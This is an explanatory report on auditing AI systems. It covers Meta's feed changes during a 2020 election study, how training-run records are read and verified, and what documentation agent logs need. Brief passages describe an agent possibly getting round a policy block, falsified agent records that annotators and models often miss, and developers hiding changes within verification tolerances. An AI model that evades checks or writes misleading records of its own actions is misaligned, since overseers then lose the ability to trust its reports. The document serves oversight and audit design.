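Bagchi and colleagues later used the same Facebook links dataset to question a prominent study of the 2020 US election. The study, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, was a randomized experiment that ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Some Facebook users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In a *Science* editorial, *Context matters in social media*, Thorp and Vinson (2024) note that the study's researchers included independent academics and Facebook employees.

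During the experiment, Facebook's parent company, Meta, made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The control group therefore didn't see the usual feed for part of the study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by around 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the reported effect.

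A rough estimate can be made by assuming that the changes reduced the untrustworthy share in the algorithmic feed by 24% and didn't affect the chronological feed. The ordinary algorithm would then have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed if the changes were in force for the whole experiment, or about 32% less if they were in force only from November 3 and viewing was equal each day. In both cases the algorithm still reduces exposure, but by less than 40.9%.

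These figures are only illustrative, because the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. Bagchi and colleagues also note that the two periods don't match exactly, and that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

The experiment's comparison could be perfectly accurate for those three months and still not apply to the algorithmic feed people normally see, because the feed may have been different at the time. Bagchi and colleagues couldn't have settled this from viewing data alone. The data show a drop, but users might have changed their habits or publishers might have posted less. The explanation came from a congressional committee's work on the January 6 attack and from press reports. Bagchi told University College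 Dublin that the team became alarmed when it realized that the experiment had coincided with the changes to the feed.

Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study. Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, thought that the paper didn't need a correction but that readers should know about the concerns. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This general caution was fair, but readers couldn't learn from it that the ranking system had changed during the experiment.

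The argument has since widened to the independence of Meta's academic partners. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) had stated that the outside researchers were fully independent and received no payment from the company. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), project members González-Bailón and Lazer reject the charge that they gave industry partners control over how variables were coded, but agree with their critics that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* answers that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

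These replies address different questions. Even if Meta told its academic partners about the changes and the academics worked independently, readers of the papers may not have learned what they needed to know. The omission doesn't show that anyone selected the data to flatter Meta. The company said it changed the feed to limit election misinformation, and Bagchi and colleagues don't accuse it of trying to influence the study. They warn that a platform could do so if it knew that researchers were watching, because platforms don't have to register major changes to their algorithms.

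The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes consistently, and see laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act as one way to make independent audits possible. An auditor comparing two months of chatbot logs would also need a dated record of changes, because the developer might have changed the model or its system prompt in between.

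## Records of training runs

Readers of the Facebook feed experiment lacked a dated list of changes to the feed. When developers train a model, they usually keep a dated list of changes to the training run, among other records. An outside auditor might use these records to find out whether the model was trained on test questions, where an unwanted behavior came from, or whether the developer trained the model as claimed. But several open projects have documented that even the engineers who ran the training can't always explain what their records show.

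### What a training record contains

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.48 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 23%. After each batch of text, a program called the optimizer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each adjustment is called a step, and a long run takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

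| Part of the record | What it holds | What a reader also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | Which texts the model read at each step | The texts as the run actually loaded them |
| Code and configuration | Software versions, model design, settings | When and why engineers changed them |
| Loss curve | The model's error at each step | Any steps the engineers discarded |
| Checkpoints | The weights at intermediate stages | The optimizer's state and the position in the data |
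| Reward functions | The code or model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning | The version in use at each attempt |
| Reinforcement learning samples | The attempts and their scores | Which version of the model made each attempt |
| Engineers' notes | Decisions, mistakes and suspicions | Other records to check them against |

A checkpoint that holds only the weights isn't enough to continue a run exactly. *CropCop* (2026), which describes a small model for diagnosing plant diseases, lists what else the model's checkpoints hold, including the states of the optimizer and random number generators, the position in the data and a fingerprint of the configuration. If these were missing, an interrupted run could resume as a different experiment without anyone noticing.

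In reinforcement learning, the program that updates the weights and the workers that generate attempts keep separate states and may advance at different speeds, according to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026). An attempt logged at step 5,000 may therefore come from an earlier version of the model, which matters to an auditor who wants to know when a behaviour first appeared. The auditor also needs the reward function, because they can't tell from a high score what the developer was rewarding.

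### One spike with several possible causes

Marin is an open project that publishes its training runs. The loss of its 8-billion-parameter model jumped briefly after about 2.7 trillion tokens. Around that time, the team had moved the run to a different cluster of chips, tripled the batch size, raised the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) by 70% and changed its schedule. The team had also corrected a setting for how the model represents word positions, because it had mistakenly kept Llama 2's setting instead of using Llama 3's as intended. The team attributes the spike to this correction but didn't investigate further.

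The curve alone is compatible with other explanations, such as a problem in the data. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum2 Technical Report*, traced two early spikes in a JetBrains model to text with very little variety, such as one token repeated throughout a sequence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also links spikes to repeated phrases.

The new chips could have been faulty. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they sometimes computed wrong results without reporting an error. On one question-answering task, some of these machines produced loss spikes. One spike came near the end of training and left a model that got every test question wrong.

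Moving to another cluster also meant restarting the run, which can introduce errors. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a case in which the optimizer lost its step count when training resumed. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

Timing doesn't settle the question, because restarts are common. *MoFa* (2025) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model. If each failure forced a restart, a randomly chosen moment would have roughly a one-in-six chance of falling within half an hour after a restart.

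A better test is to rerun the training from a checkpoint before the spike with one thing changed, such as the chips, the data or the setting. Marin kept permanent checkpoints only every 20,000 steps and deleted the temporary ones in between. At the batch sizes it used around the spike, 20,000 steps cover 84 to 250 billion tokens, so an outsider might have to repeat a lot of training to reach the spike.

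Skipping a batch of data to test whether it caused a loss spike can also mislead. An engineer can use a tool such as *TokenSmith* (2025) to extract the batch the model was processing when the loss jumped, and then skip it. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes from a small model, even though the kinds of tokens involved followed no systematic pattern. Skipping them also made the model learn less well. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) attributes spikes to interactions between the data and the state of the optimizer, so text that triggers a spike at one step may be harmless at another.

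### Smooth curves can hide faults

A normal-looking loss curve is weak evidence that training went well. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch on the faulty machines, the loss was nearly identical to that on a healthy machine, but the weights increasingly diverged. They could attribute the divergence to hardware only because they had trained an identical model on a healthy machine at the same time.

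Software faults can be just as hard to see. Wen and colleagues at Amazon tested how three training frameworks handled five newly released models. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, meaning training continued without an error and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the researchers' checks for stable training.

In one case, the software loaded some of the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with rows and columns swapped. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the stability checks. An outsider who knew the correct starting loss would have noticed the error immediately. In another case, which left no such clue, the software excluded the token that ends a reply from what GLM-5.3-Flash was learning, so the model wasn't trained to stop. Wen and colleagues found most of the silent faults by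 comparing each part of the training with a trusted reference, such as the model's official release. They were testing their own system and chose new models, where faults are likely, so their count doesn't show how often finished models contain such errors.

A curve can also change when the model's behaviour hasn't. Halfway through training, Kojic and colleagues moved from 32 machines to 16, and a secondary loss that measures how evenly the model uses its parts dropped noticeably. The software estimates this loss from a running average, which became more accurate because each machine now processed more pieces of every batch. A reader who didn't know about the move might think the model had improved.

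Published curves may leave out part of the run. When the loss of K2-V2, another openly documented model, stayed too high for too long, a monitoring program restarted training from an earlier checkpoint. *K2-V2* (2025) omits the discarded stretches from its loss curve. The caption discloses the omission, and a separate chart also counts the spikes in those stretches. Without the caption and chart, a reader would think the run was more stable than it was.

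The log of a 120-billion-parameter model contains an overlap. Its first run ended at step 3,009, and the next began at step 2,909. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) explains that the last checkpoint was corrupted, so the team resumed from the previous one. From the step numbers alone, an auditor could not rule out that the team had deliberately discarded 100 bad steps.

### What Marin's notes explain

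In 2022, Meta published a logbook of the training of its OPT-175B model. *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online textbook, calls this release unprecedented. Some projects now release much more. *Olmo 3* (2025) comes with the checkpoints, data and code from every stage of its development. The Marin project also publishes its engineers' accounts of what they did and why.

These accounts explain numbers that an outsider would probably misread. The *Marin 32B Retrospective*, on a larger model, reports that the Marin team cut the batch size from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 at step 18,500 and restored it about 2,500 steps later. The team had gone from four groups of chips to three and needed a number divisible by three, but the change looks like an attempt to improve the training.

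This model's loss spiked many times. At around step 72,000, the team added a limit on unusually large updates to the weights. An outsider could see from the configuration that the limit was off between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, but would need the notes to learn that the team had switched it off by accident. Marin thinks running without the limit may have made the instability worse.

Some outsiders who saw the loss curve told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought it was probably fine. The loss then spiked and didn't return to its previous level. An engineer wrote "I dunno why" in Marin's report on the spikes. The team tried skipping the step, rebuilding the optimizer's state and switching to another optimizer, but none of this worked for long.

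The spikes stopped when the team added QK-Norm, a change to the model's design that keeps certain values in its attention mechanism from growing too large. Marin concluded that the attention mechanism had caused the instability. The fix supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. As Marin acknowledges, Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so different settings might also have worked.

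The notes also contain mistakes. Marin wrote its account of the 8-billion-parameter model after the run and warns of possible inaccuracies. The account gives the increase in batch size as 50% in one passage and threefold in another. The recorded sizes, 4 million and 12 million tokens, show that it was threefold.

Even in an open project, an outsider can't reconstruct everything. One of Marin's run reports can't display its charts from a private project. *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon*, the notes on a side experiment, explains that the run is the third of its name because the first two had "uninteresting config problems", but doesn't describe those problems. If nobody checked the chips for errors when the smaller model's loss jumped, no later reader can rule out a brief hardware fault.

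### Errors that developers found in their own runs

The Marin team found two errors while investigating odd results near the end of the 32-billion-parameter run. The first odd result was a score of 54.7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, which was about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. Marin's model did much better when the team reformatted the questions.

The team found that it had accidentally trained the model on the test questions. The model had learned them in a format without calculation tags and did badly in the standard format, which includes the tags. Marin had already changed its code to exclude the file of test questions, but the run used a copy of the data stored before the change.

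An outsider could easily have missed this, because the current code appears to exclude the test questions and an auditor looking for leaked questions would normally expect a suspiciously high score. A search of the stored data would have found them. Marin then repeated this stage of training with different mathematics data and a better shuffle, and the score rose to 69.1%. Because Marin made both changes at once, the increase doesn't measure the effect of the leaked questions alone.

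The other clue was a lasting shift in the training loss near step 190,000. The loss on separate validation text didn't change, which pointed to the training data and away from an unstable model. Marin hadn't changed the mixture of data, but it already suspected its method of shuffling, which chose the item for position *x* as

*p*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*,

where *N* is the number of items and *a* shares no factor with *N*. This uses every item exactly once but can mix them badly. With *N* = 1,000, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on, so a file that starts with one kind of text produces a run that starts with it too. The shift disappeared when Marin used a more thorough shuffle.

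An outsider would have had a better chance of finding this error, because the formula and the data order are enough to work out what the model read at each step. But the outsider would also have needed the validation loss and a reason to look for the error.

Kojic and colleagues found a similar error in the JetBrains model, whose loss dipped 16 times in each phase of training. Their software had sorted the text so that duplicates landed in the same place in each of the 16 parts of the data. An outsider might have suspected the data because the dips were evenly spaced, but would have needed to know how the software sorted and divided the text to explain them. The team left the duplicates in because they were hard to remove and had no measurable effect on training.

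### Retraining parts of a run to verify it

All these examples assume that the records are genuine. A developer that wanted to hide some of its training data could invent a data list, or even checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check, building on earlier work on proving who had trained a model. The developer supplies a full record of the run, called a training transcript, which includes the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. The verifier then repeats parts of the training.

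1. The developer commits to the transcript, for example by handing over hashes of the data, code and checkpoints, before it knows which parts the verifier will test.
2. The verifier picks a segment between two checkpoints, *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ.
3. Starting from *W*ᵢ₋₁, the verifier trains on the listed data with the listed settings and gets new weights, *W*′ᵢ.
4. The verifier compares *W*′ᵢ with *W*ᵢ and rejects the segment if they differ too much.

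In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud measure the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, roughly

‖*W*′ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier can test only a few segments. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and 10 are false. A random sample of 20 has about an 18% chance of including a false one. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to retrain about 258 segments, roughly a quarter of the run. Choi and colleagues therefore also flag suspicious segments using checks that need less compute, such as looking for unusual changes in the validation loss or weights.

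If a segment passes, the verifier has good evidence that the listed data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not of what happened before the first checkpoint. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains on private data first and then on the approved data. The verifier must therefore also establish that the first checkpoint was an untrained model, and that the last one is the model the developer uses. Developers may also refuse to reveal their data and weights, so the check may require a trusted third party or a technical way to keep them secret.

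Randomness in hardware makes the comparison harder, because repeating the same training run can produce different weights. Computers round numbers, so the result of a calculation can depend on the order of operations. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some difference in the weights, and a dishonest developer might hide small changes within that tolerance.

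Exact agreement is possible in some conditions. Ma and colleagues used a compiler that fixes the order of operations, and all 15 of their healthy machines produced identical results. But they trained each model on a single machine, whereas large runs use thousands of chips.

Their results also suggest that a strict test would sometimes reject honest developers. Some of the faulty machines had worked properly until developers used them for training, so a developer could submit a truthful transcript that a verifier with healthy chips can't reproduce. On one machine, the weights matched exactly until step 450 and then quickly diverged. Most of the faulty machines diverged at similar rates, even though some made far more errors than others. A large mismatch may therefore have a small cause. The verifier would need other evidence to tell a hardware fault from a false record.

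A verifier can also confirm that a record is genuine without understanding it or noticing errors in the training run. Marin's run with the leaked test questions should pass this check, because a verifier who retrained on the stored data would get matching weights. The model that never learned to stop should also pass, as long as the verifier used the same faulty software.

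## Documentation proposed to accompany logs

Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers have proposed documentation that would help outsiders understand logs, mainly of AI agents. Their proposals overlap on many of the facts a reader needs. They do less to establish that a log is complete, and there is little evidence yet on whether the documentation helps readers in practice.

### What an agent's log has to show

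Nian and colleagues start with what an auditor has to decide. In their example, a company's AI agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. The auditor must establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Each answer depends on a different property of the log, which they call a dimension of auditability.

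| Dimension | Main measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary fields recorded for each | The log shows a database query but not its arguments or result |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the log, and the amount missing | The log omits retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Share of policies that the log can settle | The log has no field for approvals |
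| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility | The log names the agent that called a service but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Four levels, from no protection to digital signatures | Someone can edit an entry without leaving a trace |

A run is auditable under this definition if its log reaches a minimum level on all five dimensions. The right minimums depend on the deployment, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how to set them.

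They also considered making interpretability a separate dimension, but decided that action recoverability largely covers it, because that dimension already measures whether the log contains the necessary fields. The Hugging Face investigation suggests otherwise. Wijk and colleagues had the full text of the agents' messages and still mistook the name PHASEONE for a stage of a project. A log could score well on all five dimensions and mislead an outside reader in the same way.

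### Measuring the gaps in the email example

Lifecycle coverage is one of the dimensions that existing tools neglect most. In the email example, the log shows that the agent queried the customer records and sent an email. It doesn't show that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the content, or that a person approved the new version. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the agent sent an acceptable email on its first attempt or found a way around a block.

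Nian and colleagues define two measures for such gaps. A phase is an unbroken series of steps of the same kind.

Lifecycle Phase Coverage = phases visible in the log / phases that occurred

Gap Burden = total length of the phases that are not visible, in steps or in time

The paper gives no numbers for the example, so suppose the run had ten steps.

| Phase | Steps | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the customer records | 2 | Yes |
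| Trying to send the first email | 1 | No |
| Policy check that blocks it | 1 | No |
| Rewriting the email | 4 | No |
| Approval by a person | 1 | No |
| Sending the approved email | 1 | Yes |

Lifecycle Phase Coverage is 2/6, or 33%, and Gap Burden is 7 steps. The two measures could rank possible improvements to the company's logging differently.

| Added to the log | Lifecycle Phase Coverage | Gap Burden |
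|---|---|---|
| The rewriting | 3/6 = 50% | 3 steps |
| The block and the approval | 4/6 = 67% | 5 steps |

Adding the rewriting leaves a smaller gap, but the auditor still would not know about the block or the approval. Neither measure reflects how much a phase matters to the question, so a company trying to minimize Gap Burden might log the wrong things.

An auditor also can't calculate either measure from the log alone. The same log, with one query and one email, could also come from a run in which the agent sent the email at the first attempt and nobody blocked or approved anything, in which case coverage would be 100%. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that the software didn't record. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, and call this an open problem.

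### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card to make these properties visible to outsiders. It has six questions that the makers of an agent system would answer publicly. The researchers partly fill in a card for Aegis, a tool that some of them built. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

| Question | Answer for Aegis |
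|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and policy decision |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation between agents |
| Which policies can software check? | Configurable rules, with the decision stored beside each call |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate caller and session, with only part of the chain above them |
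| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery |

The card is useful mainly because it helps readers interpret missing entries. A reader who finds no delegation in an Aegis log might conclude that the agent worked alone. The card would correct this by disclosing that Aegis doesn't record the whole chain.

The last question will have a good answer for few systems. Nian and colleagues tested a partial remedy that embeds a hidden statistical signal in each agent's text to identify which agent wrote it. In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent without conventional logs. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, attribution accuracy was only 22% to 24%. The method can recover authorship but not other missing information, such as a lost approval.

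### Logging from inside or outside the agent

A card can disclose that a log is missing some actions, but designers also have to decide where to record them. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found a trade-off between two kinds of logging.

Most tools log through code built into the agent's software. AgentTrace, for example, wraps the agent's methods and records their arguments, their results and whatever reasoning the agent exposes. This captures context close to its source, but only where someone has added logging code. Other tools observe the agent from outside. AgentSight monitors encrypted connections and the operating system's kernel, so it can record model traffic and the agent's system-level effects without changing the agent.

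If an agent writes and runs a cleanup script, the inside log might contain the user's request, the agent's reasoning and the command that started the script. An outside observer could record every file the script deleted, including files the agent never mentioned, but not which request led to the deletions. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent exceeded its instructions needs both records, along with a shared identifier or accurate times to match them. According to Wang and colleagues, only a few tools combine the two.

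*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) described an earlier form of this trade-off. A deployer's logs may better show how a tool affects an agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may show more about the effects of the tool itself. Tool providers also have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse, so an auditor may find a second record made for purposes other than the audit.

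Gaps are especially likely where one component hands work to another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a program that asks an outside service to act, then crashes after the service has acted but before saving the result. The program's log then contains a request without a result, and a reader could easily conclude that the action failed. An entry in the service's own log would show that it succeeded.

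Wang and colleagues also found that existing tools usually record inputs, outputs and timing, but less often the agent's reasoning or permissions. Permissions are easy to leave out because someone has to link each one to the action it allowed, whereas software can observe a tool call directly. Auditors need to know an agent's permissions to decide whether it exceeded them.

Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine 16 frameworks for building agents. It found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log that the framework writes itself, and the other 13 keep no such log. The model quoted source code for each verdict, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16, but no human annotator checked these verdicts.

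### Fields in existing formats and draft standards

Inspect is open-source software for running AI evaluations, maintained by UK AISI. Its log format shows what a reader gets when one program runs, records and scores a test. According to import documentation from Transluce, which makes a tool for analysing transcripts, the header names the task and the model, and each sample has its messages, scores, identifier, repetition number and target (the expected answer). A third-party guide on SkillsMP also lists fields for the run's plan, its status and any error.

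The target is particularly useful. In the experiments on failed runs, models usually found the mistaken step more often when they had the correct answer. The status field prevents auditors from mistaking an interrupted run for a finished one.

A format can also cause misreadings. According to UK AISI, an autumn 2026 release of Inspect fixed a fault that could make damaged logs look empty. An auditor might have concluded from such a log that no runs had taken place. The same release fixed a fault in tool approval, where the approval step could receive arguments that were unvalidated or converted differently. A log entry reading "approved" would then have been true, but the approver might not have seen the exact arguments that the tool received.

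OpenTelemetry is a general standard for recording what software does, and its conventions for generative AI specify names for the details of model and tool calls. Each call is recorded as an entry called a span, with a link to the span that started it, so a reader can follow a request through several components. The 2025 conventions required the name of the operation and the provider for a model call but made the prompts and replies optional, so a log could follow the standard without containing what anyone asked the model.

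Three other documents from standards and security bodies cover different parts of the problem. Zhao and colleagues compared them as they stood in September 2026.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI 300-1, a draft from NIST, the US standards institute | Public documentation of datasets and models | Whole systems, including approval steps and other controls |
| AIMS, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on identity and permissions for agents | Seven minimum fields for audit records, which must be tamper-evident | Details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient |
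| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks from the security organization OWASP | Logging of those details, among other safeguards | A way to detect actions that the software never logged |

A log that meets the minimum in the AIMS draft could record that an agent requested "send email" without showing whether the email went to the company's lawyer or to a journalist. The draft is stricter about approvals. It doesn't count a click in the agent's interface as authorization unless the click is tied to a grant from the authorization server. But each deployment has to supply its own policy, and because AIMS is still a draft, it creates no legal duty.

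A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, covers evaluations and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. This caution is useful for interpreting scores but not individual log entries.

### Documenting incidents and audits

Logs adequate for everyday monitoring may not be enough to investigate an accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of information that investigators need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. It recommends storing a separate log for every component, including filters and the code that parses the model's replies. The model's log should include the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the reasoning and planned actions, and the final output.

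Separate logs help an investigator assign a fault to the right component. For example, someone who saw only SWE-agent's incomplete record might blame the model for not trying an action that the harness had rejected. A log of the model's output would show the attempt.

An auditor's report needs documentation too, since most people will read the report and never see the logs. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors report six things: who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. For each, auditors should also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations.

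Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 to see how often reports already include this. They gave a report 2 points for each item it covered comprehensively, 1 for each it covered minimally and 0 for each it omitted.

| Item | Average score |
|---|---|
| What was evaluated | 1.25 |
| How | 1.15 |
| Review | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
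| Selection and payment of auditors | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports included nothing about access, and 17 included nothing about how the auditors were chosen or paid. Practice also varied within organizations. Four documents from Google DeepMind had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed it. The reports are now old, and newer ones may score higher. For instance, Wijk and colleagues' report on the Hugging Face attack explains in detail what OpenAI let them see and remove.

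### A minimum set of documentation

No single proposal covers everything an outside reader needs. The table combines them and gives the mistake that each item would prevent.

| Field | Misreading it prevents | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, tools and safeguards | Assuming that a safeguard was active because a later version has it | Zhao and colleagues; the NIST draft covers only models and datasets |
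| Inputs and outputs of each component | Blaming the model for what a filter or parser did | *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* |
| Arguments of each action | Confusing an email to a lawyer with one to a journalist | Nian and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; OWASP |
| Result of each action | Taking a request for a completed action | *Visibility into AI Agents*; Nian and colleagues |
| Blocked attempts, retries and approvals | Taking a retry after a block for a first attempt | Nian and colleagues |
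| Permission tied to exact arguments | Taking a click for authorization | Zhao and colleagues; the IETF draft in part |
| Chain of delegation | Blaming the last agent for another agent's instruction | Nian and colleagues |
| Policy and version | Judging an action by a rule that came later | Zhao and colleagues; IETF draft |
| Expected answer and score, for tests | Taking a wrong grade at face value | Inspect |
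| Writer of each record | Taking the agent's account for independent evidence | Zhao and colleagues |
| Whether an item was observed or inferred | Taking an analyst's guess for the agent's reasoning | Wang and colleagues |
| Auditor's access, selection and payment | Taking a restricted audit for a thorough one | Staufer and colleagues |

An auditor would also want to know whether each command ran on a live server or in a sandbox. In the build repair example, the seriousness of deleting the archive depended on this. An operator could provide this information in one field per run.

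Some of these items are much harder to provide than others. An engineer can automatically add the model's version in a single line, but a complete chain of delegation may cross several companies, each with its own format. Even a shared format may not solve this, since similar-looking fields can have different meanings in different frameworks, as Wang and colleagues found.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

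The EU AI Act will make some of this documentation compulsory for high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system, from the deployer, who uses it.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
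| 13 | The provider's instructions must, where relevant, describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | The deployer must do the same with the logs under its control |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring logs that an outsider could understand. But it is meant for deployers, who know their own operations and can usually ask the provider questions. The Act gives authorities separate powers to demand information, but it doesn't require explanations written for an independent auditor.

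Article 12 is also quite general. It requires systems to log events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where systems must at least log when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Lawmakers could write this list because the task is narrow, and it would be much harder to write one for an agent that can use any tool.

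An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. Technical standards may supply some of the missing detail before then. The international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft awaiting approval (stage 50.20) as of August 28, 2026. A European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was also under approval in late September. Zhao and colleagues couldn't read either text, so their comparison doesn't show whether the standards fill the gaps they found.

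### Cost, volume and privacy

Aegis adds so little delay that, at least for this tool, slower performance is a weak reason for developers to object to this recording. Nian and colleagues measured the delay over 1,000 tool calls. The median was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by 23.1 milliseconds or less, whereas a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These figures don't include the cost of storing the logs or paying people to review held calls, which may well be a bigger burden than the delay.

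Volume is a more serious problem, because recording more makes a log harder to read and may not add the fact an auditor needs. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest set of records sufficient for each purpose. Researchers could remove one type of record at a time and see which conclusions change. Until someone does this, designers have to guess what to leave out.

Software can reduce how much readers have to go through without deleting anything from the log. UK AISI's *inspect ai.log* describes options to load only a log's header or to exclude chosen fields. UK AISI's *Log Files* warns that the text version of a log takes much more space and can load slowly above 50 megabytes, though it doesn't recommend either of its two formats for every purpose. A reader who excludes fields should note which ones, since the result is a partial log.

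Detailed logs can conflict with the principle of data minimization in EU data protection law, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues list possible remedies, including redaction, encryption and selective recording, but acknowledge that they haven't established which would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

As a compromise, the mail gateway in the email example records a hash of each attachment instead of the attachment itself. An auditor can then check, without reading the document, that the agent sent the one a person approved. But the auditor couldn't use the hash to find out whether the document contained a customer's medical history. To check compliance with a policy about content, someone would have to keep the text or let a trusted person inspect it.

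*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests redacting reports or limiting them to the parts of a log that aren't sensitive, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about the user. It also recommends weighing the need for complete logs against storage costs and privacy when deciding how long to keep them. The AI Act's six-month minimum is one such compromise, but it could be too short for harm discovered a year later.

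### Explanations that mislead

The audited party would write much of this documentation, and it could be wrong or self-serving. A label such as "routine cleanup" can make a harmful deletion look harmless, and a hurried reader may read the label and skip the command. Mistakes can also enter later. Wang and colleagues describe a tool that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Unless the result is marked as a reconstruction, a reader may think the agent wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore want each item to show whether it was observed, summarized, annotated or inferred, and to link to the original entries.

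Dai and colleagues used aider's falsified records to test how well readers notice false entries. In 14 runs, the record contained an invented sentence. When they asked Claude Sonnet 5 only what had happened in those runs, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. When they asked whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14. Asking this helped much less with omissions. The model flagged only 7 of the 14 records from which aider had left out a reply, and it also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful.

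People did no better with a larger set of altered records. Twenty annotators read 115 records, each altered by the researchers in one place, with three annotators assigned to each record. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean originals as altered. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 49% of the altered records, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model couldn't find them even when comparing the copy with the original, so cruder tampering would probably be easier to notice.

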